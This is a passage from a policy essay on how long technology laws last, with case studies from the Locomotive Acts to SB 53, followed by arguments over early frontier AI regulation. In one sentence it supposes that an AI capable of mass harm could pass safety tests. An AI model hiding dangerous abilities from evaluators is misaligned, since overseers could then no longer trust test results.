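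### Federal programmes and executive orders

*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) found that Congress often restructured or ended federal programmes it had created. This was most likely when the parties' strength in Congress differed most from what it had been when the programme began.

The University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* describes research on all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003. In each of its first ten years, a programme had a 4% to 5% chance of major change or termination, including a 1% chance of termination. If those chances stayed constant, about 90% of programmes would still exist after ten years, but only 60% to 66% would have survived without major change. Older programmes were less likely to be terminated or undergo major change.

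When the previous majority party lost an average of 10% of its seats, spending on programmes fell by around 4%. Howell expected the programmes from President Obama's first two years to be the most exposed after Republicans won the House in 2010. The best known of them, the Affordable Care Act, survived a 2017 repeal attempt by one vote in the Senate, but later that year Congress removed its penalty for going without insurance.

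The study has no comparison group of programmes that Congress nearly created, so these survival rates are not estimates of persistence. The University of Chicago article attributes the survival of old policies to the interest groups and officials that gather around a programme over time, while Freitas-Groff found that policies survive because attention moves elsewhere.

SB 53 has neither kind of protection. It pays no benefits, so few people would lose money if it were repealed, and attention to AI is not fading. Its best protection may be that the companies it regulates would gain little from repeal. Illinois's law may eventually have its auditors to defend it.

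Executive orders look more fragile, because a new president can cancel one with a signature. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, Thrower (2017) tried to explain why some last longer than others. Orders that presidents issued during conflict with another branch of government tended to last longer. In *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, Thrower attributes this to their higher quality and broader agreement.

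About three-quarters of all executive orders have never been formally revoked. That figure overstates how durable they are, because presidents do not need to revoke an order that has already served its purpose. Orders that moved, sold or released government property between 1937 and 2021 were about nine percentage points less likely to be revoked than other orders. Later presidents had less to gain from revoking them, because revoking an order does not bring back land the government has sold.

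### Choosing comparable technology rules

No similar dataset exists for technology rules, so the evidence comes from individual cases. Four are useful to compare: Britain's Locomotive Acts, the US guidelines on recombinant DNA, US export controls on encryption, and the US children's privacy law. Each covered a technology that was new to most of the public, and enough time has passed to see what happened. The rules also differ in legal form.

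The four are also famous, which makes them a biased sample. People remember the Locomotive Acts because a man walking with a flag in front of a car now seems absurd. Dull rules that worked well or quietly lapsed are less likely to become examples.

### Britain's Locomotive Acts

In the 1860s, the powered vehicles on British roads were mostly steam engines for farm work and haulage. They could weigh 14 tons, and they frightened horses and blocked narrow lanes. An act of 1861 limited them to 10 miles per hour in the country and 5 in towns. The Locomotives Act 1865 cut the limits to 4 and 2 and required a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. In 1878 Parliament dropped the flag but kept the speed limits and the walker, who now had to be 20 yards ahead.

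These rules made some sense for a steam engine the size of a small house, but they also applied to the light motor cars that French and German inventors later developed. In October 1895, police in Farnham stopped a small petrol car built by John Henry Knight, and a court fined him and his assistant for using a locomotive without a licence.

Manufacturers and enthusiasts lobbied for a change, and a Liberal government introduced a bill in 1895. It lapsed when the government fell, but the Conservatives passed a new version the next year. From November 1896, vehicles under three tons could travel at up to 14 miles per hour with no one walking in front. Heavy engines stayed under the older rules.

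The restrictions lasted 31 years but can explain only part of Britain's late start in making cars, which critics have blamed on them. Karl Benz patented his petrol car in 1886, so the acts held back a practical motor car for only about ten years. They may have done more damage to steam vehicles, which British engineers had been running on roads since before the railways.

The replacement rules lasted too. The Motor Car Act 1903 raised the limit to 20 miles per hour. Its sunset clause would have ended the act after 1906 unless Parliament renewed it. Parliament kept renewing it, and the limit remained until 1931, perhaps because renewing an old rule is easier than agreeing on a new one.

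### The 1976 guidelines on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA research joins genetic material from different organisms. In 1974, leading biologists asked colleagues to pause some of these experiments until they understood the dangers. In 1975, scientists discussed safeguards at a conference in Asilomar, California. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines in June 1976.

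The guidelines banned a few kinds of experiment, including the cloning of genes for powerful toxins. They assigned the rest to four levels of laboratory containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed facilities. Each institution had to set up a committee to review the work. A laboratory that broke the rules could lose its NIH funding. Private companies had no legal duty to follow the guidelines, though many said they would.

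Members of Congress introduced several bills in 1977 and 1978 to turn the guidelines into binding law, but none passed. Meanwhile, experiments suggested that the risks were much smaller than scientists had feared. NIH relaxed the rules substantially starting in 1979 and exempted most experiments within a few years. The guidelines still applied in 2025, almost half a century after NIH issued them, and local committees still reviewed the riskier research.

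This was legally the weakest of the four rules. It survived because NIH could loosen it as evidence came in, so biologists had little reason to campaign to abolish it. If Congress had written the 1976 containment levels into a statute, it would have had to pass a new act to change them.

NIH could rely on laboratory tests of whether modified bacteria would escape and spread, which was a fairly specific fear. AI regulators have no comparable way to establish that a whole class of models is safe, and new models may have abilities that earlier ones lacked. An AI agency with the same freedom might therefore tighten its rules as often as it relaxed them.

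### Encryption export controls

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the Cold War, the United States classified strong encryption as a munition, and exporting it required a government licence. This affected few companies until the 1990s, when ordinary software began to need encryption for email and online payments.

From 1992, companies could get quick approval to export some products with encryption keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and it became less secure every year as computers improved. In 1995, a French student broke a 40-bit key from Netscape's web browser in eight days, using spare time on about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. Netscape offered Americans a version with 128-bit keys, but foreign customers had to use the 40-bit version.

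Software companies argued that export controls on encryption were causing them to lose sales to foreign competitors, while law enforcement and intelligence agencies wanted to keep the controls. In 1996, President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's export rules. These temporarily allowed companies to export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop a way for the government to recover the keys. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the controls on publishing source code violated free speech, but it later withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case. In January 2000, the Commerce Department allowed companies to export most consumer encryption of any strength after a technical review.

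Some paperwork is still required, and the old limit kept making people less safe after the government dropped it. In 2015, fifteen years later, researchers discovered that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using the weak export-grade keys, because programmers had never removed support for them.

### The children's privacy law and its twin

Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) in October 1998. Operators of websites aimed at children under 13, and operators who know a user is under 13, must get a parent's consent before collecting the child's personal information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) writes the detailed rules, which first took effect in April 2000.

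The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act has lasted 28 years and become stricter. The FTC extended its rules to photographs, location data and tracking identifiers in 2013 and updated them again in 2025. In 2019, Google and YouTube agreed to pay $170 million to settle claims that they had broken the law. The FTC cannot change the age limit, because Congress put it in the statute. The Senate voted in 2024 to extend protection to teenagers, but the House did not pass the bill before that Congress ended.

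The same spending package contained another law about children on the internet, the similarly named Child Online Protection Act (COPA). COPA made it a crime for commercial websites to let minors see sexual material that was "harmful to minors", punishable by fines of up to $50,000 and up to six months in prison. Publishers and civil liberties groups sued, arguing that it would also restrict what adults could read. Courts blocked the law before it took effect, and the block became final in 2009 when the Supreme Court refused to hear the government's last appeal.

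The same Congress passed both laws on the same day to protect children, so neither legal form nor public interest in protecting them explains the difference. COPA threatened publishers with prison and restricted lawful speech. COPPA mostly required a privacy notice and a parent's permission, and many websites avoided both by refusing users under 13.

### Early AI rules

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, lasted less than 15 months. One of its provisions directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order, and President Trump revoked it on his first day in office, 20 January 2025.

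Biden's order is an exception to Thrower's finding about conflict between the branches, since Republicans controlled the House when he signed it. Its influence also outlasted it, because the state laws kept its compute threshold and the federal AI Safety Institute that Biden's administration created still exists as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The chip diffusion rule lasted an even shorter time. The Commerce Department issued it in January 2025, a week before Biden left office. It would have let close allies buy advanced AI chips fairly freely, limited sales to most other countries, and kept countries such as China largely cut off. Nvidia and several governments objected. Companies were due to comply from 15 May, but on 13 May Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

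The department had also restricted chip sales to China in October 2022, using the same type of regulation. Trump's administration loosened those controls in 2025 but did not abolish them. Politicians in both parties wanted to restrict China's access to chips, while the diffusion rule also restricted friendly countries.

Colorado's 2024 AI act was a statute, but legislators still replaced it before it took effect. It would have required developers and users of AI in areas such as hiring, lending and housing to take reasonable care against discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 but immediately asked legislators to improve it. In August 2025, they moved its start from February to June 2026, and they replaced it in 2026. Something similar happened to New York's original RAISE Act.

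The EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Most were due to apply from August 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the delay had become law, moving the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The delay did not affect the act's duties for general-purpose models, which already applied.

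### Legal form, attention or burden?

| Rule | Legal form | Burden on industry | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotives Act 1865 | Statute | Heavy | Parliament exempted light vehicles after 31 years |
| Recombinant DNA guidelines | Funding condition | Heavy, then light | NIH relaxed them; still applied in 2025 |
| Encryption export controls | Agency regulation | Heavy | Government lifted most of them in 2000 |
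| Children's privacy law | Statute with agency rules | Moderate | In force and stricter |
| Executive Order 14110 | Executive order | Light | Trump revoked it within 15 months |
| Chip diffusion rule | Agency regulation | Heavy | Withdrawn two days before companies had to comply |
| Colorado AI act | Statute | Heavy, on many businesses | Replaced before taking effect |
| EU high-risk duties | Statute | Heavy, on many businesses | Postponed by 12 to 16 months |
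| EU general-purpose model duties | Statute | Moderate, on few companies | In force |
| SB 53 | Statute | Light, on few companies | In force |

A rule's legal form mainly affects how fast it can end. Trump could cancel Executive Order 14110 in an afternoon, while Colorado's legislators needed two years and several votes to replace their act. But legal form doesn't reliably predict which rules survive. The DNA guidelines had very little legal force but outlived most of the other rules, while legislators delayed or replaced two of the AI statutes before companies had to comply.

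Attention explains the older cases better. Public concern about recombinant DNA faded after the 1970s, and the guidelines survived. Interest in road vehicles and encryption grew as new industries developed, and the restrictions fell. But more attention can also strengthen a rule. Parents' worries about the internet kept returning after 1998, and the FTC made its privacy rules stricter. The direction of change depends on whether the new attention comes mainly from companies that want fewer restrictions or from people who want protection.

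For the AI rules, attention explains little, because all of them were prominent and their outcomes still differed.

The size of the burden best fits the pattern of which rules lasted. Governments removed, replaced, relaxed or delayed every rule in the table that imposed a heavy burden, but of the lighter rules they have removed only Executive Order 14110. The contrast between COPPA and COPA supports this explanation. So does the EU Act, where legislators delayed duties that affect thousands of businesses but left those for a small number of model developers in force. In each case, the rules being compared had the same legal form and came from the same legislature.

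Ten rules are too few to settle the question, especially when they were judged "heavy" or "light" after their outcomes were known. The cases also influenced one another. Trump's return to office led directly to the end of two of the rules, and fear of falling behind the United States probably made Europeans more willing to delay a third. A light burden may itself be a sign of political weakness, because legislators often reduce a law's demands until its opponents will accept it, and those opponents have then won most of what they wanted before the law passes.

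Freitas-Groff found that a policy's expected effect on the state budget made no difference to its persistence. This neither supports nor contradicts the burden explanation, because a budget cost is spread over all taxpayers, most of whom will never lobby about it, whereas Nvidia had the money and the motive to fight the diffusion rule.

### How long SB 53 might last

Federal preemption is a greater threat to SB 53 than repeal by California. Repeal is unlikely soon because the law costs the largest developers little, several of them have accepted it, and Democrats have controlled both chambers of the state legislature for almost thirty years.

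SB 53's persistence, meaning how much its passage raises the chance that California has such a law years later, is probably lower than its chance of survival. If the legislature had rejected the bill in September 2025, the AI break-ins of summer 2026 would have given its sponsors a strong argument for trying again. To illustrate with invented figures, the law might have an 85% chance of being in force in 2035, while California might have had a 60% chance of having a similar law by then if the bill had failed. Passing it in 2025 would then have added 25 percentage points, well below the effect that Freitas-Groff found for close referendums.

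The details of California's law may last longer than the law itself. If legislators had started again in late 2026, they might have chosen a different compute threshold, revenue test or definition of a reportable incident. Now that those provisions are in the statute, a later bill is more likely to amend some of them and leave the rest. The age limit in the children's privacy law has stayed at 13 through every revision since 1998, and the 10^26 threshold is still in use even though the executive order it came from is no longer in force.

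## The arguments for and against accepting the side effects

Legislators have to decide whether to accept a frontier AI law's side effects before anyone knows how large they will be. People who agree that advanced AI could cause mass deaths disagree about whether the side effects are worth accepting.

### The decision as a comparison

Compared with passing nothing this year, the value of passing a law is:

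Net value = harm prevented + what regulators learn − cost − harm from drift + effect on later laws

Learning from a safety law is valuable only if it leads to better decisions, as when an incident report reveals a new kind of accident. The law's effect on later laws is positive if it makes good ones more likely, but negative if it provokes a weak federal law that bars stricter state laws or makes legislators think they have done enough.

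| Term | What supporters of early laws expect | What critics expect |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | Developers keep safety promises they might otherwise drop | Paperwork distracts safety staff, and large developers ignore small fines |
| What regulators learn | Officials and the public hear about dangers sooner | Companies publish vague documents and leave incidents unreported |
| Cost | A few rich companies do slightly more than before | Developers lose time to foreign rivals, and small companies fall behind |
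| Harm from drift | Narrow definitions and limits on lawsuits contain it | Courts misread the law, or companies capture the regulator |
| Effect on later laws | Other governments copy and improve the text | An early mistake spreads and becomes hard to correct |

Suppose that ten developers each spend $5 million a year on compliance, and that the catastrophe the law is meant to prevent would do $1 trillion in damage. The law would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of that catastrophe by 1 in 20,000. If it raised the chance by the same amount, it would add $50 million a year in expected damage, as much as the developers spend on compliance. Nobody can measure changes that small. When the potential damage is this large, compliance spending rarely decides whether a law is worthwhile, and the most serious critics argue that regulation could make a catastrophe more likely.

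### How regulation could make AI more dangerous

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, makes this case through four short fictional stories. In one, a federal agency must approve every new AI model under rules that Congress passed before a major technical advance and that nobody has updated since. A safety researcher suspects that her company's latest model has dangerous abilities that nobody has explored. Her manager orders her to work instead on a minor flaw in how the model recognises faces with tattoos or piercings, because the agency won't approve it until she fixes the flaw.

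This argument assumes that legislators will usually aim at the wrong risks, and that companies will move their safety staff to whatever the law checks. The first assumption is plausible, since even safety researchers disagree about what would make AI safe. SB 53 avoids much of the problem by letting each company write its own framework. A manager might still prioritize a test the company promised last year over a danger someone noticed this week, because breaking the framework violates the law. But the company can change the framework if it publishes its reasons.

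The other stories involve much heavier rules:

- A small research group cannot get permission to use enough computing power for a harmless experiment, while large AI companies and defence contractors get theirs easily.
- The United States shuts down its AI companies after a frightening film, and within four years researchers in other countries have reached the same point with less concern for safety.
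- A licensing law makes useful open models illegal, and three AI companies come to dominate the economy.

California, New York and Illinois do not ration computing power, ban AI development or license models. 1a3orn also made these predictions conditional on heavy regulation and did not expect every story to come true. The predictions are therefore weak arguments against SB 53 itself but stronger ones against laws it might lead to. 1a3orn would object if SB 53 led to licensing, but a supporter who hopes for that outcome would count it as a benefit.

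The story about research moving abroad resembles a common argument that the United States must avoid safety rules to stay ahead of China. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice". He agrees that AI raises national security problems but argues that they require stronger rules. His reply works better against people who want no rules than against 1a3orn, whose story assumes only a ban strict enough to make researchers leave.

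*AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024) focuses more on governments' incentives. In the discussion below the essay on the forum LessWrong, Tabarrok argued that companies are better than governments at taking future costs into account. A farmer about to retire, unlike a politician about to leave office, has an asset to sell and a reason to look after it, because exhausted land would sell for less.

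One reader replied that democracy would be pointless if representatives cared only about themselves, and that voters' interests extend beyond the next election. The farming analogy is also incomplete, because a buyer pays less for exhausted soil, but an AI company's share price does not reflect harm to strangers unless the company expects to pay for it. Shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, so they have little financial reason to distinguish between a disaster that would bankrupt it and one a hundred times worse. Tabarrok accepts that companies' incentives are badly flawed but doubts whether governments would improve them.

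In the same discussion, the AI researcher Richard Ngo complained that people who want regulation to prevent extinction had written very little about regulatory capture. He feared that the strictest proposals could lead to totalitarianism, or put governments in charge of making AI safe when companies would do it better. He also rejected the argument that people must try a risky policy because the world is doomed without it. If that prediction is wrong, he argued, the policy may damage a world that would have been fine.

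Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that he had often raised capture with Ngo and considered it the most likely outcome. He argued that surgery often goes badly too, but doctors still operate on patients who would otherwise die. Another participant said that nearly all the policy researchers they knew had thought about capture. Ngo answered that he meant written analysis, which he had rarely seen.

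Kokotajlo's minimum proposal was for companies to report what their internal systems can do and publish their reasons for believing those systems are safe. SB 53 requires something similar, though companies send their reports on internal use to the state in confidence. A regulator that cannot approve or block a model has few favours to give, so companies gain less by capturing it, but they can still lobby it to accept empty reports.

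How much delay people will accept depends partly on how dangerous they think AI is. Another participant, Matthew Barnett, estimated how much a one-year pause would harm people alive today. About 0.7% of them die each year, so he thought a pause would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.7 percentage points to be justified. By the same reasoning, a one-week delay would have to cut it by about 0.013 percentage points, or 1 in 7,400. This threshold is too high unless advanced AI would prevent nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived, and it ignores future generations. Still, the reasoning explains why someone who puts the risk at 10% may accept SB 53 but reject a long pause, while someone who puts it at 80% may want both.

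### Objections to state laws

Other critics accept that government should do something about catastrophic risk but object to states doing it. Frazier (2025), in *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act*, examined New York's bill shortly before the legislature passed it. He made several predictions:

- A fine of $10 million would be a minor expense for a large developer but could ruin a small one.
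- A short-staffed attorney general would pursue small developers, because large ones have better lawyers.
- Judges with little technical training would decide what "reasonable protections" meant, and later courts would follow their mistakes.
- Developers could not know in advance whether a model posed an "unreasonable risk", so they would write ever-longer reports to protect themselves.
- There would not be enough qualified auditors, and each state might need its own.

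New York's amendments removed most of the provisions behind these objections. The final law doesn't ban unreasonably risky releases or require audits, and its main duties apply to companies that can afford them. But New York also cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million, which has increased the worry about deterrence.

The audit problem now arises in Illinois, where developers hire and pay their own auditors. Bullock expects the auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. He thinks Illinois cannot prevent this because the law gives the state no explicit power to write detailed rules for audits.

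A year earlier, Frazier, Ball and Rozenshtein (2024) made a broader case against SB 1047 in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*. They doubted that California, which then faced a $60 billion deficit, could recruit people qualified to oversee AI developers, or that its legislators could weigh national security without access to classified information. They also expected states to adopt differing rules. Their most basic objection was that California would be deciding for the whole country how much risk to accept. They wanted Congress alone to regulate AI models, but would let states regulate uses of AI such as hiring.

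SB 53's first months give some support to their objection about capacity. Bullock describes xAI's safety framework as cursory and says California has no realistic way to demand a better one. But federal officials have also struggled. In June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from everyone. Bullock calls this an improvised licensing system that gave the company no due process. A country without a frontier law may therefore still face abrupt and costly government intervention.

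Frontier AI laws have not formed a patchwork of conflicting state requirements. Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that New York's RAISE Act "harmonizes directly with existing rules", and Illinois used much of the same text. Keith reports that at a panel in December 2026, Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA took his example of conflicting duties from online child safety, describing laws that required websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do so. Frazier's concern that courts in different states would interpret similar texts differently remains untested.

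The objection that one state would be choosing for everyone also applies when the state does nothing. If California had no frontier law, companies based there would decide how much risk people in Ohio and Texas bear, and those people have even less say over a company than over Congress. Ball and Rozenshtein are right that Congress would be more representative. Their argument is much weaker when Congress doesn't act, although they suggested that its inaction might be deliberate.

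### The imperfect law in hand

The best-known reply to these critics is the law professor Peter Salib's *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025). Salib was puzzled that writers who took catastrophic risk seriously kept opposing the bills aimed at it. He thought their criticisms were mostly accurate but would apply to any law, since every statute has some vague words, every regulator has a limited budget, and every fixed fine is harder on a small company. To justify rejecting RAISE, he argued, its critics would have to describe a better bill and show that Congress was likely to pass it.

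Salib also argued that one state law could not create a patchwork, and that other states would find it easier to copy that law than to write their own. If bad state laws did multiply, Congress could displace them then.

Ball and Rozenshtein had already rejected the idea of keeping preemption in reserve. They argued that companies plan large AI investments years in advance, so a harmful state law could push the industry onto a worse path before Congress corrected it. This is a serious objection to SB 1047, which could have stopped a release. It matters less for SB 53, because an investor is unlikely to change a plan worth billions of dollars because of a few required reports.

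Events since June 2025 have supported some of Salib's argument:

| Salib's claim | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Other states would copy a well-drafted law | Illinois did, and New York rewrote RAISE to match California's law |
| Congress would not pass an AI safety law soon | It had not |
| If such bills failed, worse laws or none would follow | SB 1047 failed, and California passed SB 53 a year later |
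| Congress could displace bad state laws if necessary | Repeated attempts at preemption had failed |

California's experience counts against Salib's reasoning. SB 1047's critics helped defeat it, and a year later they got a clearer and less burdensome law. The new law left out SB 1047's shutdown requirements and outside audits, and the state went a year without a law. Still, the case shows that rejecting an imperfect bill does not always leave a state with no law. New York's legislature avoided a similar delay by passing RAISE and then letting the governor negotiate changes.

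Congress is also a weaker safeguard against harmful state laws than Salib supposed. If it is too divided to pass a safety law, it may also be too divided to remove a state's. State legislators should therefore be fairly confident that their own text would be acceptable if it stayed in force for years.

### Supporting a weak law while wanting a stronger one

Some people want an international ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe. They could see SB 53 as a distraction, but when no stronger bill is competing with it, they lose little by supporting it, since a public endorsement takes an afternoon. An organisation that campaigns for a weak law for years loses more, because it could have spent that time on a stronger one.

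Some people who would accept the side effects expect weak laws to prevent little harm directly. An AI system that could kill everyone could probably also pass a safety test, and a company that dislikes its safety framework can rewrite it. They mainly hope the laws will provide information. If a model does something alarming in a test, governments could learn of it from published results or a protected whistleblower while they still have time to react.

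This depends on companies reporting what goes wrong. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* gives two discouraging examples from 2026. OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks uncertainty about which incidents the EU requires companies to report may partly explain this. Clearer definitions would help, though a company may still read them narrowly when a report would embarrass it.

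Another hope is that passing a small law will make legislators more willing to pass a larger one. Psychologists call a similar effect "foot in the door", in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a bigger one. Beaman, Cole and colleagues reviewed experiments on it in 1983 and found mixed results, including some in the opposite direction. The experiments tested individuals, so they are weak evidence about a legislature whose members and lobbyists change.

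Supporters of this position concede that voters may tire of regulation or assume that the state has already dealt with the problem, and that useful products may arrive later. They also concede that a legal duty might displace better safeguards that companies would have chosen for themselves, although this is less worrying because companies tend to weaken their voluntary commitments. Someone who thinks extinction is likely will accept all of these disadvantages for a small reduction in risk, but someone who thinks it very unlikely may reasonably refuse, especially if the law's main benefit is to make a ban more politically acceptable.

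### Waiting when a choice is hard to undo

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained in 1974 why it can be better to postpone an irreversible choice. Their example was the development of a natural area. Once the owners build, they cannot restore the area, but if they wait a year, they can still build and may know more about what the area is worth. The expected benefits of building now should therefore exceed the expected costs by enough to make up for losing the chance to use better information later.

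The same reasoning can apply to a law that is hard to repeal. Suppose, with invented figures, that a law has a 60% chance of turning out well and a 40% chance of turning out badly. A good law is worth 10 points a year, a bad one costs 8 points a year, and the period that matters is ten years. If nobody can repeal the law, the expected value of passing it now is:

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 = 28 points

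If legislators wait a year and learn by then whether the law would be good, they pass only a good one, which then has nine years to work:

0.6 × 90 = 54 points

Waiting is worth 26 points more than passing the law now, though passing it now is better than never passing it. This result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Pass now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| No repeal; legislators learn whether the law is good and are certain to act later | 28 | 54 |
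| The same, but only a 50% chance that legislators act later | 28 | 27 |
| The same as the first case, but legislators learn nothing | 28 | 25.2 |
| The same as the first case, but legislators can repeal a bad law after a year | 56.8 | 54 |

Salib's argument is about the chance of acting later. In the example, waiting is better only if that chance is above 52%. In June 2025, when the country had no frontier laws, he had reason to doubt that it was that high. The chance has since risen in many states. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November 2026, and suggest that states may move faster than Congress.

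Supporters also question whether legislators would learn much by waiting. The state can get some evidence without a law, as when outsiders discover a break-in, but it may never see a company's assessment of a model that only its staff use unless a law requires the company to share it. A reporting law can therefore give legislators information for their next decision, which is an advantage over both a strict law and no law.

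In this example, waiting stops being worthwhile once someone's confidence that the law is good exceeds about 89%. Someone who is 95% sure should therefore favor passing it now, even if legislators would be certain to act in a year. Two people can accept the same reasoning about irreversible choices and still disagree because one is surer that the law will work.

A bad law does more harm the longer it lasts. Each extra year it would last adds an expected 3.2 points to the case for waiting, while the benefit lost by waiting one year remains 6 points. But a good law also does more good the longer it lasts, so more is lost if the chance to pass it is missed. A narrow defeat can last too, since most proposals that narrowly failed in referendums were still not in force a century later. Evidence that laws last therefore favours neither side until someone has judged whether the law is good and whether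 legislators would get another chance.

The harm from AI may also be harder to reverse than the law. Legislators can amend a statute, even if slowly, but nobody can recall every copy of an open model or bring back people killed in a disaster. If so, Arrow and Fisher's reasoning supports delaying a dangerous release until its developer knows more. Reporting laws like SB 53 do not impose that delay. A power to hold back a particular model would, but misusing it would do much more harm than misusing a reporting law.

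### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British academic David Collingridge described a related problem. A new technology is easiest to control early on, before anyone knows its effects. By the time people understand the harm, companies have built factories, customers have changed their habits, and change is slow and expensive. For example, few people in 1900 foresaw what car exhaust would do to city air, and when the damage became obvious, many cities had already grown around the car.

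People who want early laws can cite the Collingridge dilemma to argue that control gets harder over time, while their critics can cite it to argue that early legislators do not know what to control. Collingridge himself advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct, because predictions about technology are so often wrong.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, apply similar thinking to AI. They would avoid strict rules for now but have governments spend almost without limit on expertise, information and legal powers they could use later. Their example of premature regulation is the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which tried to control home taping, but the personal computer soon made it mostly obsolete. They want governments to start preparing now, because recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years. A government that waits until the danger is obvious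 may have to choose between doing nothing and acting clumsily.

Winter and Bullock expect their proposals to put only negligible burdens on companies, and they cite the Californian and New York transparency laws as evidence that such measures can pass. But a capable agency with flexible powers is also the kind most able to expand its own reach, and critics who fear capture will not see a large new regulator as a harmless precaution. Winter and Bullock answer that some regulation will come anyway if AI gains major military uses, and that an unprepared government would do it worse. Anyone who doubts that AI will become that powerful has less reason to accept this argument.

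Regulating AI may also become politically harder with time. On a Lawfare podcast about SB 1047, the law professor David Rubenstein predicted that AI laws would become harder to pass as more people learned the details and joined the debate. Congress's experience fits his prediction, but Illinois's frontier law passed the state Senate easily in 2026, after AI had become a much more prominent issue. Agreement was probably easier there because legislators had a tested text to work from and two large developers supported the bill.

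### Have developers changed their positions?

OpenAI's position has changed the most. In March 2025, Axios (2025) interviewed the company's policy chief, Chris Lehane, and reported that leading AI companies had moved from asking for regulation to promoting growth and competition with China. That August, Lehane warned Governor Newsom in a letter that state AI regulation could become another California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA). In New York, Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that one industry campaign group had put at least $300,000 into fighting AI regulation in 2025.

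The change began before the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had testified in favour of the Illinois bill two months earlier, and it now lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 among the state efforts it supports. Backing three similar laws served its interest in a common standard, so its support alone does not show that it had become more worried about safety.

OpenAI's statement of 9 September went further. Lehane (2026) asked Congress for mandatory rules based on what models can do, and preferred "meaningful action over policy perfection", in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Salib had made much the same argument for RAISE 15 months earlier. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, the company wanted testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting. It asked Congress to act before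 adjourning in December and promised to keep supporting state laws until then.

OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, including the auditing bills SB 813 and AB 1405. The others concerned biological threats and children's use of chatbots. OpenAI said it had reconsidered some of the bills because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that the company had previously lobbied against some of them.

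OpenAI's endorsement of the auditing bills is weak evidence that the company now supports laws that would be costly to it. The legislature had passed the bills before OpenAI published its statement, Newsom signed them the same day the statement came out, and neither bill requires a developer to have an audit. The national proposal would require more of the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reports that it includes "pre-deployment evaluation gates", which are checks a model would have to pass before release. These could delay releases, and delay is potentially the most expensive part of compliance for a large developer.

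Critics close to the White House suspect that OpenAI and Anthropic want rules that protect their dominance, NDTV reports. Release checks would do that better than SB 53, because they could delay challengers. OpenAI answers that the rules should cover only the few companies building the most powerful models and should not restrict open models. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public and may have wanted to reassure investors after the break-ins. A clearer test of OpenAI's motives would be whether it supports a specific bill that could delay its own next model.

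Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has also changed his emphasis. In September 2026 he welcomed a federal framework and independent auditors, and said companies should start working on safeguards without waiting for a law. He wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead*. He still ruled out stopping AI development.

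Anthropic had to change its position less. Weinberg recalls in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* that in 2025 Dario Amodei opposed the ten-year moratorium on state laws, calling it "far too blunt an instrument". By September 2026, he was asking all frontier developers to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of progress.

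The wider technology industry has changed its position less. In late November 2026, Broadband Breakfast reported that CCIA was still pressing for a single national standard and was not among the nine organisations that Representative Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act. At the December panel, Schruers agreed that AI needed more oversight but still argued that differing state rules would be hardest on small businesses.
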